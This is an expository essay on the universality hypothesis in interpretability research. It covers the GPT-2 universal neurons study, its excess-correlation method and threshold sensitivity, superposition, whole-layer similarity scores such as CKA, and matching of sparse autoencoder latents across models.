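# What the GPT-2 universal neurons findings imply for the universality hypothesis

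## The universality hypothesis and the terms needed to test it

The universality hypothesis is the claim that different artificial neural networks develop analogous features and circuits without being designed to. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a curve in a picture. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights (the learned connection strengths) that join them into a computation. The hypothesis matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network computes by examining its internal parts, because it helps determine whether findings about one network are likely to apply to others.

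In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared individual neurons across GPT-2 models that differed only in random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Only 1 to 5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other models. Researchers disagree about whether this low figure counts against universality or whether neurons are the wrong things to compare. Gurnee and colleagues took it as further evidence that the single neuron is the wrong unit for analysing most of what a network does. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what the hypothesis was originally about.

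### The three claims of 2020

The hypothesis owes its current form to Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay that came out of long study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They put forward three claims about neural networks, on the model of three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann's third claim, that cells form rather as crystals do, turned out to be badly wrong, and they chose the comparison with that in mind: they called their own claims speculative and thought them worth stating strongly anyway. In brief:

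1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and each corresponds to a direction.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

A "direction" in the first claim is a list of numbers, one for each neuron in a layer. If the layer's *n* neurons have activations *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ on some input and the direction is *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ, the value of the feature on that input is the weighted sum *w*₁*a*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ. A single neuron is the special case in which one of the *w*'s is 1 and the rest are 0. Olah and colleagues often found it convenient to talk about single neurons, but they allowed from the start that other combinations would sometimes work better.

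The third claim uses this definition. It is about features and circuits, and it applies to neurons only where a feature coincides with one. Two networks could share every feature and still have no matching pair of neurons. The full claim also requires circuits to match. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom, and an analogous circuit in another network would need the same parts in the same arrangement.

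### The original evidence

By 2020, it was already widely known that image models learn some of the same features. The first layer of a network trained on natural photographs reliably learns Gabor filters, small striped patterns that detect edges at a given angle. For later layers, Olah and colleagues presented two families of neurons as evidence. Curve detectors respond to a curved line or boundary at a particular orientation, and together they cover all orientations. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side of a patch and smooth, slowly varying image on the other, which often happens where an object stands in front of a blurred background. Both families appeared in four networks with different designs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), and a couple of low-level features also appeared in models trained on Places365 instead of the usual ImageNet.

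They called their own evidence "anecdotal" and left open whether a few low-level vision features were the exception or the rule. They were also wary of earlier studies, which had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, because correlated neurons can detect importantly different things. A detector of fur texture and a sophisticated detector of dog bodies, for example, would fire on many of the same pictures. They wanted researchers to first establish what a feature detects, then show that this very feature, and not a correlated one, forms in many models, and finally show that the same pattern of weights connects it to its neighbours in each.

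Researchers had done the first stage fairly carefully for curve detectors in InceptionV1. They generated images that excited the neurons as much as possible, and the images showed curves. When they rotated pictures that excited one detector, it stopped responding and the detector for the next orientation began to respond. They also set the weights of a curve circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the learned version. Repeating this work across several models was harder.

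In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) found these detectors as individual neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. They also broke down the weights leading into such detectors in three networks besides InceptionV1. In each, they found one group of earlier neurons that respond to high-frequency texture and another that respond to low-frequency texture, set on opposite sides of the patch. This is roughly the kind of evidence for a shared circuit that the 2020 essay had asked for, though it covers only one simple feature.

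Olah and colleagues had also named a result that would count as extremely strong evidence for universality: a feature first noticed in artificial networks and then found in a brain. Neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, have since reported something close to it. They recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice viewing 5,100 natural images, trained a network to predict the responses, used it to design sets of very dissimilar images that should all excite a given neuron, and showed these to the same mice. Many neurons divided their patch of the visual field in two. One part responded best to a fixed pattern, while the other responded to almost any piece of a preferred texture. In about 77% of the neurons they sampled,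 the second part responded best to higher spatial frequencies than the first. Ding and colleagues write that this "closely parallels" the artificial detectors. The parallel is loose, because no one had defined the artificial detectors as tolerating shifts of the texture. It also concerns early vision, where mice and image models process much the same edges and textures, and it gives little reason to expect the same of language models.

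### Neurons, and why features may not line up with them

A GPT-2 model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps for each token a list of numbers, a vector, which it updates step by step. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Feed-forward layers, which alternate with them, work on each token separately, and these contain the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied. A neuron takes the token's current vector **x** and computes

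*a* = σ(**w** · **x** + *b*)

where training has set the input weights **w** and the bias *b*, and σ is a fixed function that leaves large positive sums almost unchanged and flattens strongly negative ones to nearly zero. The result is one number, the neuron's activation on that token. The model multiplies it by a second list of weights and adds the product back into the token's vector. GPT-2 medium has 24 feed-forward layers of 4,096 neurons each, or 98,304 in all.

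It makes sense to look at neurons before other directions because the function σ acts on each neuron separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that this "breaks the symmetry" between a neuron's own direction and all the others in the layer. Without σ, one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and have an identical model with entirely different axes. Features are therefore somewhat more likely to line up with neurons, though they often don't.

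InceptionV1 contains a neuron that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images that activate it most contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, or shiny bonnets, so it is not detecting some subtle feature that cats and cars share. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

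One explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Olah and colleagues found it in the car detector mentioned above. InceptionV1 has no pure car detector in the next layer and instead spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. This works because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so later layers can distinguish them by the overall pattern of activity. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, which leaves room for the extra features. Elhage and colleagues reproduced the effect by training a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions and recover them. The network stored only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but it stored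 more than two, with some interference between them, when each was rarely active.

Polysemantic neurons can correlate weakly across two networks even when the networks represent the same features. Suppose each neuron adds up *k* independent features of equal variance, and the best-matching pair of neurons has one feature in common. Their covariance comes from that one feature and the variance of each from all *k*, so their correlation is 1/*k*. With five features per neuron, the correlation is 0.2, even if the two networks represent exactly the same features overall. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) suggests that polysemantic neurons may have hidden universal features from the GPT-2 comparison. This argument makes a low match rate compatible with shared features, but gives no reason to think the features are shared.

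Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a network with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the lowest achievable loss (the error that training minimises) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the ambiguous neuron even though nothing is in superposition. This matters for universality because pairing A with C or D gives exactly the same loss, so two training runs could easily settle on different pairs.

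To compare features, then, someone must first find them, and the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁(**x**)**d**₁ + *f*₂(**x**)**d**₂ + …

Here **x** is the vector of activations, **b** a constant, each **d** a learned direction, and each *f* the strength with which that direction is present. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty pushes most strengths to zero on any one token. Each unit of the autoencoder, together with its direction, is called a latent. In their main run, Bricken and colleagues extracted 4,096 latents from a layer of 512 neurons and found them more monosemantic than the neurons. A latent is only a candidate for a feature the model uses, and it may depend on the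 autoencoder's own random seed.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that feed-forward neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as autoencoder latents do, and that about a hundred neurons are enough to control the model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. This weakens any blanket dismissal of the neuron as a unit of analysis. But the result concerns neurons within a model, and a neuron can help explain one network without having a counterpart in another.

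### In what respect alike, and across what change

"Analogous" does not specify how close the analogy must be. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels at which two models can be alike and compare them to the levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for vision.

| Level | What the models share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The same outputs for the same inputs | Two networks predict the same next token |
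| Algorithmic | The same steps of computation | Every transformer that learns to sort strings arrives at the same sorting method |
| Representational | The same information in their activations | Every network represents a token's absolute position in the text |
| Implementation | Individual components that do the same specialised job | Each network has an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it |

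Similarity at any of these levels is usually a matter of degree, and a result at one level does not settle the question at another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine elements of mathematical groups, such as the rotations and reflections of a shape, and worked out how the networks did it. The networks consistently used one general algorithm, which represents group elements as matrices. A group usually allows several such representations, and the networks varied considerably in which ones they used. The researchers therefore distinguish strong universality, in which the same features and circuits arise in all similarly trained models, from weak universality, in which models share underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. They judged that their evidence supported the weak version and went against the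 strong one.

Networks can also seem more different than they are. Modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face) had looked like a counterexample to universality because researchers found that small networks could learn quite different circuits for it. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) presents evidence that the representations in these supposedly different networks have the same geometry. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch within single models. The researchers applied an automated circuit-finding method to five Pythia language models on a simple copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits differed in structure between token-frequency bands but worked about equally well across them. In all but the smallest model, a core common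 to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. If the method can return different-looking circuits for one computation in one model, then different-looking circuits in two models are weak evidence that the models compute differently.

The reverse inference is no safer. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, two neurons that fire on the same inputs are a small case of functional similarity, because each is the last step of a subnetwork and the two subnetworks have the same output. The subnetworks may still compute that output by different steps, which is the same worry as with fur and dogs.

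A test of universality must also specify what varies between the models. This may be the model's random seed, size or architecture; the amount, order or content of its data; or the training procedure. Gurnee and colleagues varied the seed and kept architecture and data fixed. They assumed that this was the smallest possible change, so the similarity they measured would roughly bound what to expect from larger changes. *Zoom In* covered several architectures and more than one set of images, but only features that had already been identified in one network. The two results are therefore compatible, and the bound from the GPT-2 models applies only to neurons, which were the units compared. If changing the seed changes how features are spread over neurons, neurons could match poorly between two runs of the same model while features match well between two different architectures.

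## Comparing individual neurons across GPT-2 training runs

The method behind the GPT-2 result comes from earlier work on image models. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different random seeds and ran them on the same pictures. They then matched each neuron in one network with the neuron in another whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. In the first layer, some of these best matches had correlations near 1 and others only about 0.3. Gurnee and colleagues applied the same idea to language models and added a baseline, which greatly affects what their percentages mean.

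### How the matching works

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" compares five separately trained copies of GPT-2 medium, labelled a to e, and five of GPT-2 small. It runs the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and computes the Pearson correlation between each neuron in model a and every neuron in every layer of the other models. The correlation is the covariance of the two activations divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 when one activation is an increasing linear function of the other, and it ignores differences of scale. Each pair of GPT-2 medium models has about 9.7 billion pairs of neurons to compare. Storing all the activations for two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so the paper computes the correlations from running sums instead.

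Pearson correlation can miss nonlinear relationships. Li and colleagues checked for this in their image models by repeating the matching with mutual information, which measures statistical dependence of any kind, and got much the same pairs.

The best of 98,304 candidates will often look fairly good even if no neuron in the other model does the same job. Gurnee and colleagues therefore multiplied the activations in each layer of the other model by a matrix of random numbers. Each unit in the result is a random mixture of all the neurons in its layer. They found the best correlation among these mixtures too, and subtracted it. If there were nothing special about the neurons' own directions, the mixtures should match about as well as the neurons do. The excess correlation of neuron *i* is the average of this difference over the four other models:

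excess(*i*) = ¼ Σₘ [ maxⱼ ρ(*i*, *j*) − maxᵣ ρ(*i*, *r*) ]

Here *m* runs over models b to e, *j* over the neurons of model *m*, *r* over the random mixtures made from them, and ρ is the Pearson correlation. With invented numbers, the calculation for one neuron might go like this:

| | b | c | d | e | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match among neurons | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
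| Best match among random mixtures | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Difference | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

The excess correlation is 0.57, which is above the study's threshold of 0.5, so this neuron counts as universal. A second neuron with a mean best match of 0.80 and a mean baseline of 0.35 would fail with an excess of 0.45, even though it matches its counterparts more closely. The score is higher when another model concentrates a neuron's activity in a single neuron, and lower when that activity is also easy to read from many directions, even if a good single-neuron match exists.

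### How many neurons matched, and which

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in model a, or about 1.3%, had an excess correlation above 0.5, though the paper also gives the share as 1.23%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a small model from another family, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. A neuron that matched well in one of the other models usually matched about equally well in the rest. The gap in correlation between its best and worst counterparts averaged 0.049 over all neurons and 0.105 over the universal ones. The best matches also tended to be at similar depths.

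Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but call this an open question. Size probably isn't the full explanation, because GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, yet their shares of universal neurons differ by a factor of three. The GPT-2 and Pythia families also differ in training text, how they encode a token's position, and their use of dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training), any of which could contribute. GPT-2 small also has more neurons with nearly the same weights as another neuron in the same model.

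If three neurons in model a respond to the same word and model b has one neuron for it, all three can pass the threshold by matching that neuron. The 1,253 universal neurons therefore probably represent fewer than 1,253 distinct features.

The universal neurons differ from the rest in ways that suggest they are monosemantic. They are usually off and occasionally strongly on, as one would expect of a detector for something rare, whereas the summed inputs of non-universal neurons mostly follow a bell curve. They also have large weights, which training penalised, so those weights presumably improved the model's predictions.

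Many universal neurons fall into a few families. The most common kind responds to one particular word or word fragment and appears mainly in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron fires on the letter and, less strongly, on tokens beginning with it. Other universal neurons respond to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical property such as negation, or a topic such as places in Canada. All the GPT-2 models divide text into the same tokens, but this shared input format doesn't define topics. The recurrence of topic neurons is therefore stronger evidence for the universality hypothesis than the recurrence of neurons tied to particular tokens.

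Near the output, universal neurons mostly raise or lower the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. A few, called entropy neurons, make the predictions more or less spread out while leaving their ranking largely intact. They write a large vector that has almost no direct effect on the scores of individual tokens but causes the model's final normalisation step to rescale everything else.

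The models also share a pattern that the 1.3% figure doesn't measure. Gurnee and colleagues looked at weights instead of activations and found that neurons promoting a set of tokens become steadily more common after about the midpoint of the network, and that neurons suppressing tokens suddenly outnumber them at the very end. All five GPT-2 medium models show this pattern, and it is largely the same in Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Networks can evidently share this kind of organisation without sharing most of their individual neurons.

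### What the percentage depends on

The rates give a rough upper bound on how many neurons would match under changes larger than a new seed. A model trained on different text may need different features, and a model with a different width must distribute its features over a different number of neurons. These differences would normally add to those caused by the seed. But the bound is expected, not proven, and the threefold gap between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M suggests that it has to be measured separately for each kind of model.

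The percentage also depends heavily on the threshold. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principle singles out 0.5. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tried three thresholds on five GPT-2 small models at three points in training, and obtained these percentages of universal neurons:

| Training steps | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
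| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

At the last checkpoint, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the share of neurons counted as universal almost fivefold. No natural gap separates universal neurons from the others, and the "1 to 5%" figure reflects one choice of threshold on a continuous range. Still, only a minority of neurons have close counterparts at any of the three thresholds.

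The 5.71% is not directly comparable with the earlier 4.16% for GPT-2 small. Nandan and colleagues used 5 million tokens instead of 100 million, and models three-quarters of the way through training. They also scored each pair of models separately, whereas Gurnee and colleagues averaged over four pairs. A neuron with excess correlations of 0.55, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.40 counts as universal in two of the four pairs, but its average of 0.49 is below the threshold. Pairwise scoring will tend to give the higher rate because many more neurons lie just below the threshold than just above it.

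Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the early-middle layers. This persistence makes it unlikely that the matches are temporary coincidences during training.

Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of universal neurons to zero and found that the model's predictions changed substantially, most of all when the neurons were in the first layer, which fits with the many single-word neurons found there. They report that doing the same to "all" non-universal neurons produced "minimal change", and conclude that universal neurons are core components of what the model has learned. Taken literally, the second result would mean that GPT-2 small works almost as well without about 95% of its feed-forward neurons (some 35,000), which is very hard to believe. They also call these neurons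 "control" neurons, which may mean they used a smaller sample, but they give no count. Without one, the experiment shows that removing universal neurons does damage, but not whether they matter more than other neurons on average. Even a comparison of equal numbers would need to allow for the universal neurons' larger weights.

### The case that neurons are the wrong unit

The non-universal neurons have bell-shaped input distributions, which tend to arise when many independent contributions are added together. This lends some support to Gurnee and colleagues' view that the single neuron is the wrong unit of analysis.

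A small example shows how far such mixing can lower a correlation. Suppose model A gives every feature its own neuron. Model B has the same features, but each of its neurons adds up *k* of them with equal weight. The features are independent and all have variance *v*. Take A's neuron for feature *f*₁ and a neuron in B that computes *f*₁ + … + *f*ₖ. Their covariance is *v*, because *f*₁ is all they have in common. Their standard deviations are √*v* and √(*kv*), so the correlation is

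*v* / (√*v* · √(*kv*)) = 1/√*k*

This is 0.71 for two features, 0.58 for three and 0.45 for five. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) derives the same formula. The lower figure of 1/*k* given earlier applies when both models mix their features. Model B can mix features without losing information. If two of its neurons compute *f*₁ + *f*₂ and *f*₁ − *f*₂, half their sum is *f*₁ and half their difference is *f*₂. With a baseline of 0.20, as in the table of invented numbers, mixing two features gives an excess correlation of 0.51. Mixing three in each of model B's neurons gives 0.38, which is low enough that every neuron in model A would count as non-universal.

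Different seeds can produce different mixtures of features, at least in very small networks. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of networks, differing only in seed, to compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Because they knew the features, they could read from the weights how each neuron combined the features that both networks represented. Almost every neuron's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. They caution that it is unclear whether full-sized networks behave the same way, and that those networks might learn similar mixtures.

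Standard measures that compare whole layers have a similar problem. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) analysed these measures in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*. They assumed that two networks hold the same *n* features but compress them into *m* neurons by independent random mixing. When *m* is much smaller than *n*, the expected similarity is roughly *m*/*n*, so two networks that each pack the same 1,000 features into 100 neurons would score about 0.1. In their simulations, some pairs of networks that shared only part of their features scored higher than pairs with identical features, because the identical pairs were more compressed. A low score can therefore reflect how networks store their features, and ranking pairs by score may not show which networks have the most in common.

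### Why mixing is not free

These calculations assume that a network can mix its features in any way. They leave out the incentive to align features with neurons, which Elhage and colleagues traced to the activation function. If that incentive were strong, two networks with the same features should often end up with the same neurons, so a low match rate would be evidence that their features differ.

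Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested how freely a network's representations can be rotated. They took an image classifier with 92% accuracy, randomly rotated the inputs to one layer's activation functions, froze that layer, and retrained the layers after it. In a purely linear network, the later layers could have undone the rotation, but here they could not, and accuracy dropped significantly. When they rotated and froze successive layers this way, the network did about as badly as one whose early layers had never been trained.

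Brown and colleagues also compared image networks trained from different seeds and found that they did not converge on one set of neurons. The average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing of neurons hardly changed as the networks were made up to 32 times wider. In all but the narrowest networks, the correlation was lower between trained networks than between untrained ones. Many different arrangements of neurons seem to work well, even though most random ones do not. When two networks shared the same frozen early blocks, their later neurons matched considerably better, so chance differences early in training may help determine which arrangement a network learns.

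Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, found somewhat more agreement. They measured how the match between two image networks changed as they gradually rotated one network's axes. Across different seeds, architectures and datasets, the networks' unrotated axes aligned better than chance. This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' results, since alignment can be better than chance and still be weak.

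Arora and colleagues, whose results favour neurons as the unit of analysis within a single language model, also examined how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. Their method identified 257 neurons, and they selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. The groups matched categories that Jack Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model using learned features instead of neurons. Because Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand and knew the earlier categories, the agreement is suggestive at most. It illustrates how two models could have corresponding groups of neurons even if their individual neurons don't correspond.

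The wrong-unit argument could also excuse any negative result. Its proponents can explain poor matches between neurons by saying that the real features are directions, and then explain poor matches between directions by saying that the method found the wrong ones. But the original case for universality relied on curve detectors and other single neurons that recurred across image models. Someone who counts those matches as evidence for the hypothesis cannot treat every failure to match as irrelevant. The argument becomes testable if its proponents choose another unit in advance, identify it separately in each model, and predict that it will match much better than neurons do. Sparse autoencoder latents are the obvious candidate.

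### Three explanations for a poor match

Suppose the best counterpart of some neuron in model A has a correlation of 0.71. This could happen in at least three ways.

The models may have the same features distributed differently across neurons, as in the example above where *k* is 2. A's neuron represents *f*₁, B's represents *f*₁ + *f*₂, and combining two of B's neurons recovers *f*₁.

They may instead have different features. For example, A's neuron might switch on for French text, while the nearest neuron in B switches on for both French and Spanish. If the two languages are equally rare in the data, the correlation is again about 0.71. If nothing else in B distinguishes them, B has no feature for French, and recombining its neurons won't produce one.

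The last possibility is that the models share a subspace (a set of directions together with all their combinations) that has no unique set of features. Suppose both models represent a place's position on a map. Model A uses one neuron for north–south and another for east–west, while model B's two neurons follow the diagonals. If positions vary equally in all directions, each of A's neurons has a correlation of 0.71 (the cosine of 45 degrees) with its best match in B. Weighted sums of either model's neurons reproduce the other's exactly, but there is no reason to treat one pair of axes as the features rather than the other.

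Li and colleagues thought their image models showed both of the last two patterns. Some neurons had no close counterpart in the other network, and groups of neurons often covered a common subspace with different individual directions. They suggested that one network might use six neurons for the subspace of human faces and another might use five. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) later matched groups of neurons by the subspaces their activations span, and found low similarity in most convolutional layers (layers that apply the same detectors across an image). So even in image models, shared subspaces do not account for all the neurons without a close counterpart.

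The GPT-2 correlations cannot distinguish between these explanations, but unmixing each model's activations separately could, because the explanations predict different results. If the models mix the same features into their neurons differently, and each feature is active only rarely, the unmixed features should match well. Liu and colleagues note that sufficiently sparse features can in principle be recovered exactly, even when they outnumber the neurons, provided the mixing roughly preserves the distances between sparse inputs. If the features differ, many of the unmixed features should have no match in the other model. If the models share only subspaces, a linear map should predict one model's activations from the other's, but the individual directions found by unmixing should vary from run to run.

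## Comparing features and whole representations across models

A neuron in one model may lack a close counterpart in another because the two models mix the same features differently, have different features, or share only a subspace. Some researchers have tried to get around this ambiguity by comparing whole layers without pairing neurons. Others have used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to unmix each model's activations before looking for matching latents.

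### Comparing whole layers

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed what became a standard score for whole layers, centered kernel alignment (CKA). To compute it, one runs two models on the same inputs and writes a layer of the first as a matrix **X**, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, after subtracting each neuron's average. The matrix **XX**ᵀ then contains the dot product of every pair of rows, and a large entry means that the layer represents those two inputs similarly. A layer **Y** of the second model gives a second table of the same size. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each treated as one long list of numbers:

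CKA = ⟨**XX**ᵀ, **YY**ᵀ⟩ / (‖**XX**ᵀ‖ ‖**YY**ᵀ‖) = ‖**Y**ᵀ**X**‖² / (‖**X**ᵀ**X**‖ ‖**Y**ᵀ**Y**‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the score runs from 0 to 1. In the second form, the entries of **Y**ᵀ**X** are proportional to the covariances between each neuron in one model and each neuron in the other. CKA adds up the squares of these entries over all pairs, whereas the GPT-2 study kept only the best match for each neuron.

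The first form shows why rotation makes no difference. Rotating a layer's axes replaces **X** with **XR**, where **RR**ᵀ is the identity matrix, so (**XR**)(**XR**)ᵀ = **XRR**ᵀ**X**ᵀ = **XX**ᵀ. Two models that store a map position along different axes would therefore score exactly 1. A model whose neurons compute *f*₁ and *f*₂ would also score 1 against a model whose neurons compute *f*₁ + *f*₂ and *f*₁ − *f*₂, because they differ only by a reflection and a rescaling, and CKA ignores both. Even a perfect score is therefore consistent with either a shared set of features or a shared subspace that has no unique set of features.

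Two models can also differ in a real way and still have a high CKA score. Suppose they share 99 independent features of equal variance. For the hundredth, one model has a neuron for French and the other has a neuron for French and Spanish, scaled to the same variance, and the two neurons have a correlation of 0.71. Each shared feature contributes 1 to the total and the mismatched pair contributes 0.71², or 0.5, so CKA is 99.5/100, or 0.995. The score also weights directions by their variance. A detector for a rare word has very little variance, so one model could lack it and the score would hardly change.

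Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. In 99.3% of cases, the most similar layer in another network was the one at the same depth. Scores based on canonical correlation, an older method that takes less account of how strong each direction is, identified the corresponding layer at most 15.1% of the time. This test shows which layer is most similar but doesn't measure how similar it is. Kornblith and colleagues also found that the subspace two networks shared was much smaller than the full layer. In a late layer of 64 units, it had about ten dimensions, which was also the number of classes in the task. The shared subspace contained the networks' strongest directions, and much of the rest could differ.

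### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used comparisons of this kind to support a much broader hypothesis that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. They compared vision models with language models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they measured the overlap between its ten nearest neighbours in the vision model's space and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model's space. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. However, the agreement reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the gap was noise or a major difference.

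Later work has weakened the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA and similar scores rise by chance in wider models, and that reporting the best pair of layers favours deeper models. They estimated the chance level by shuffling which inputs were matched across models, which serves the same purpose as the random mixtures in the GPT-2 study. After this correction, the trend towards global similarity largely disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are near neighbours remained.

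Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even this agreement is coarse. The overlap between one vision model's neighbours and one language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew from 1,024 picture–caption pairs to 15 million. In a small collection, two pictures of cars may be neighbours in both spaces because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model may place a car next to others in the same pose, while the language model places its caption next to captions about the same make. They also found that the trend towards better alignment levelled off among recent language models.

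Theorists have not settled whether images and text should lead to the same representation. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that they do for one family of training methods, provided that both depict the same world and the training pairs relate the same states of it. It proves the match only up to an arbitrary rotation, so it does not predict that individual neurons will match. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues argue that existing vision and language representations differ because of the data, and they expect the mismatch to persist at any scale.

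This dispute has little direct bearing on two GPT-2 models, because switching from text to images is a far bigger change than using a new random seed. In Koepke and colleagues' tests, models of the same modality kept their agreement as the collection grew. The dispute matters mainly as a warning about whole-layer scores, because two models can agree on broad categories and still arrange the details within them differently.

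### Matching latents between models

Bricken and colleagues also compared neurons with latents directly. They trained a second one-layer transformer that differed only in seed, and a second SAE on it. For every latent in the first SAE, they found the latent in the second whose activations correlated most strongly with it. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons the same way. One would expect this result if the models had largely the same features and mixed them differently. The comparison somewhat favours latents, though, because each latent had 4,096 candidates and each neuron had 512, and the medians are not corrected for chance.

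Latents with similar activations might still affect a model's output differently. Two latents for Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91, but the correlation between their effects on the models' output scores was only 0.23. Both raised the scores of Arabic tokens, but they differed in their small effects on many other tokens, which looked like noise. When Bricken and colleagues counted only the effect on the token that actually came next, latents with similar activations generally had similar effects. To explain why some latents still matched poorly, they suggested that the SAEs may have split features differently or the models may have had different features.

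In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token. They trained SAEs with 24,576 latents after every block of both models and found each Pythia latent's highest correlation with any Mamba latent across a million tokens. They then repeated the search with a second Pythia model, and again with a second set of SAEs on the original Pythia model.

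| What differed from the original Pythia SAEs | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| SAE seed | 0.806 |
| Model seed, and therefore the SAEs | 0.725 |
| Model architecture, and therefore the SAEs | 0.681 |

Fewer than 1% of random SAEs with the same number of latents and the same sparsity would have an average best correlation above 0.196. For over 60% of the latents, using Mamba instead of the second Pythia model changed the best correlation by less than 0.05. A latent's best match also tended to lie at the same relative depth in the other model. For neurons, the average best correlation across the two architectures was only 0.291, against 0.078 for a random baseline. This is not a fair test of neurons, because Mamba has no real equivalent of a transformer's feed-forward neurons.

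Wang and colleagues also compared the circuits that continue repeated text, which in transformers rely on induction heads. Mamba has no attention heads, but it has an induction circuit with a closely analogous structure. One difference is that Mamba often writes information about a token into its running state one position late, because of a layer that combines neighbouring tokens. The result fits the weak form of universality, but it covers only one circuit, which researchers already knew to look for.

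In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether latents are related to one another in the same way in different models. They studied pairs of language models that divide text into the same tokens, such as Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They paired latents by activation correlation, then compared the directions of the paired latents using measures that ignore rotation. One measure lists the distance between every two latents in each model and checks whether the two lists rank the distances similarly. They found that the similarity between middle layers was high compared with that of randomly paired latents.

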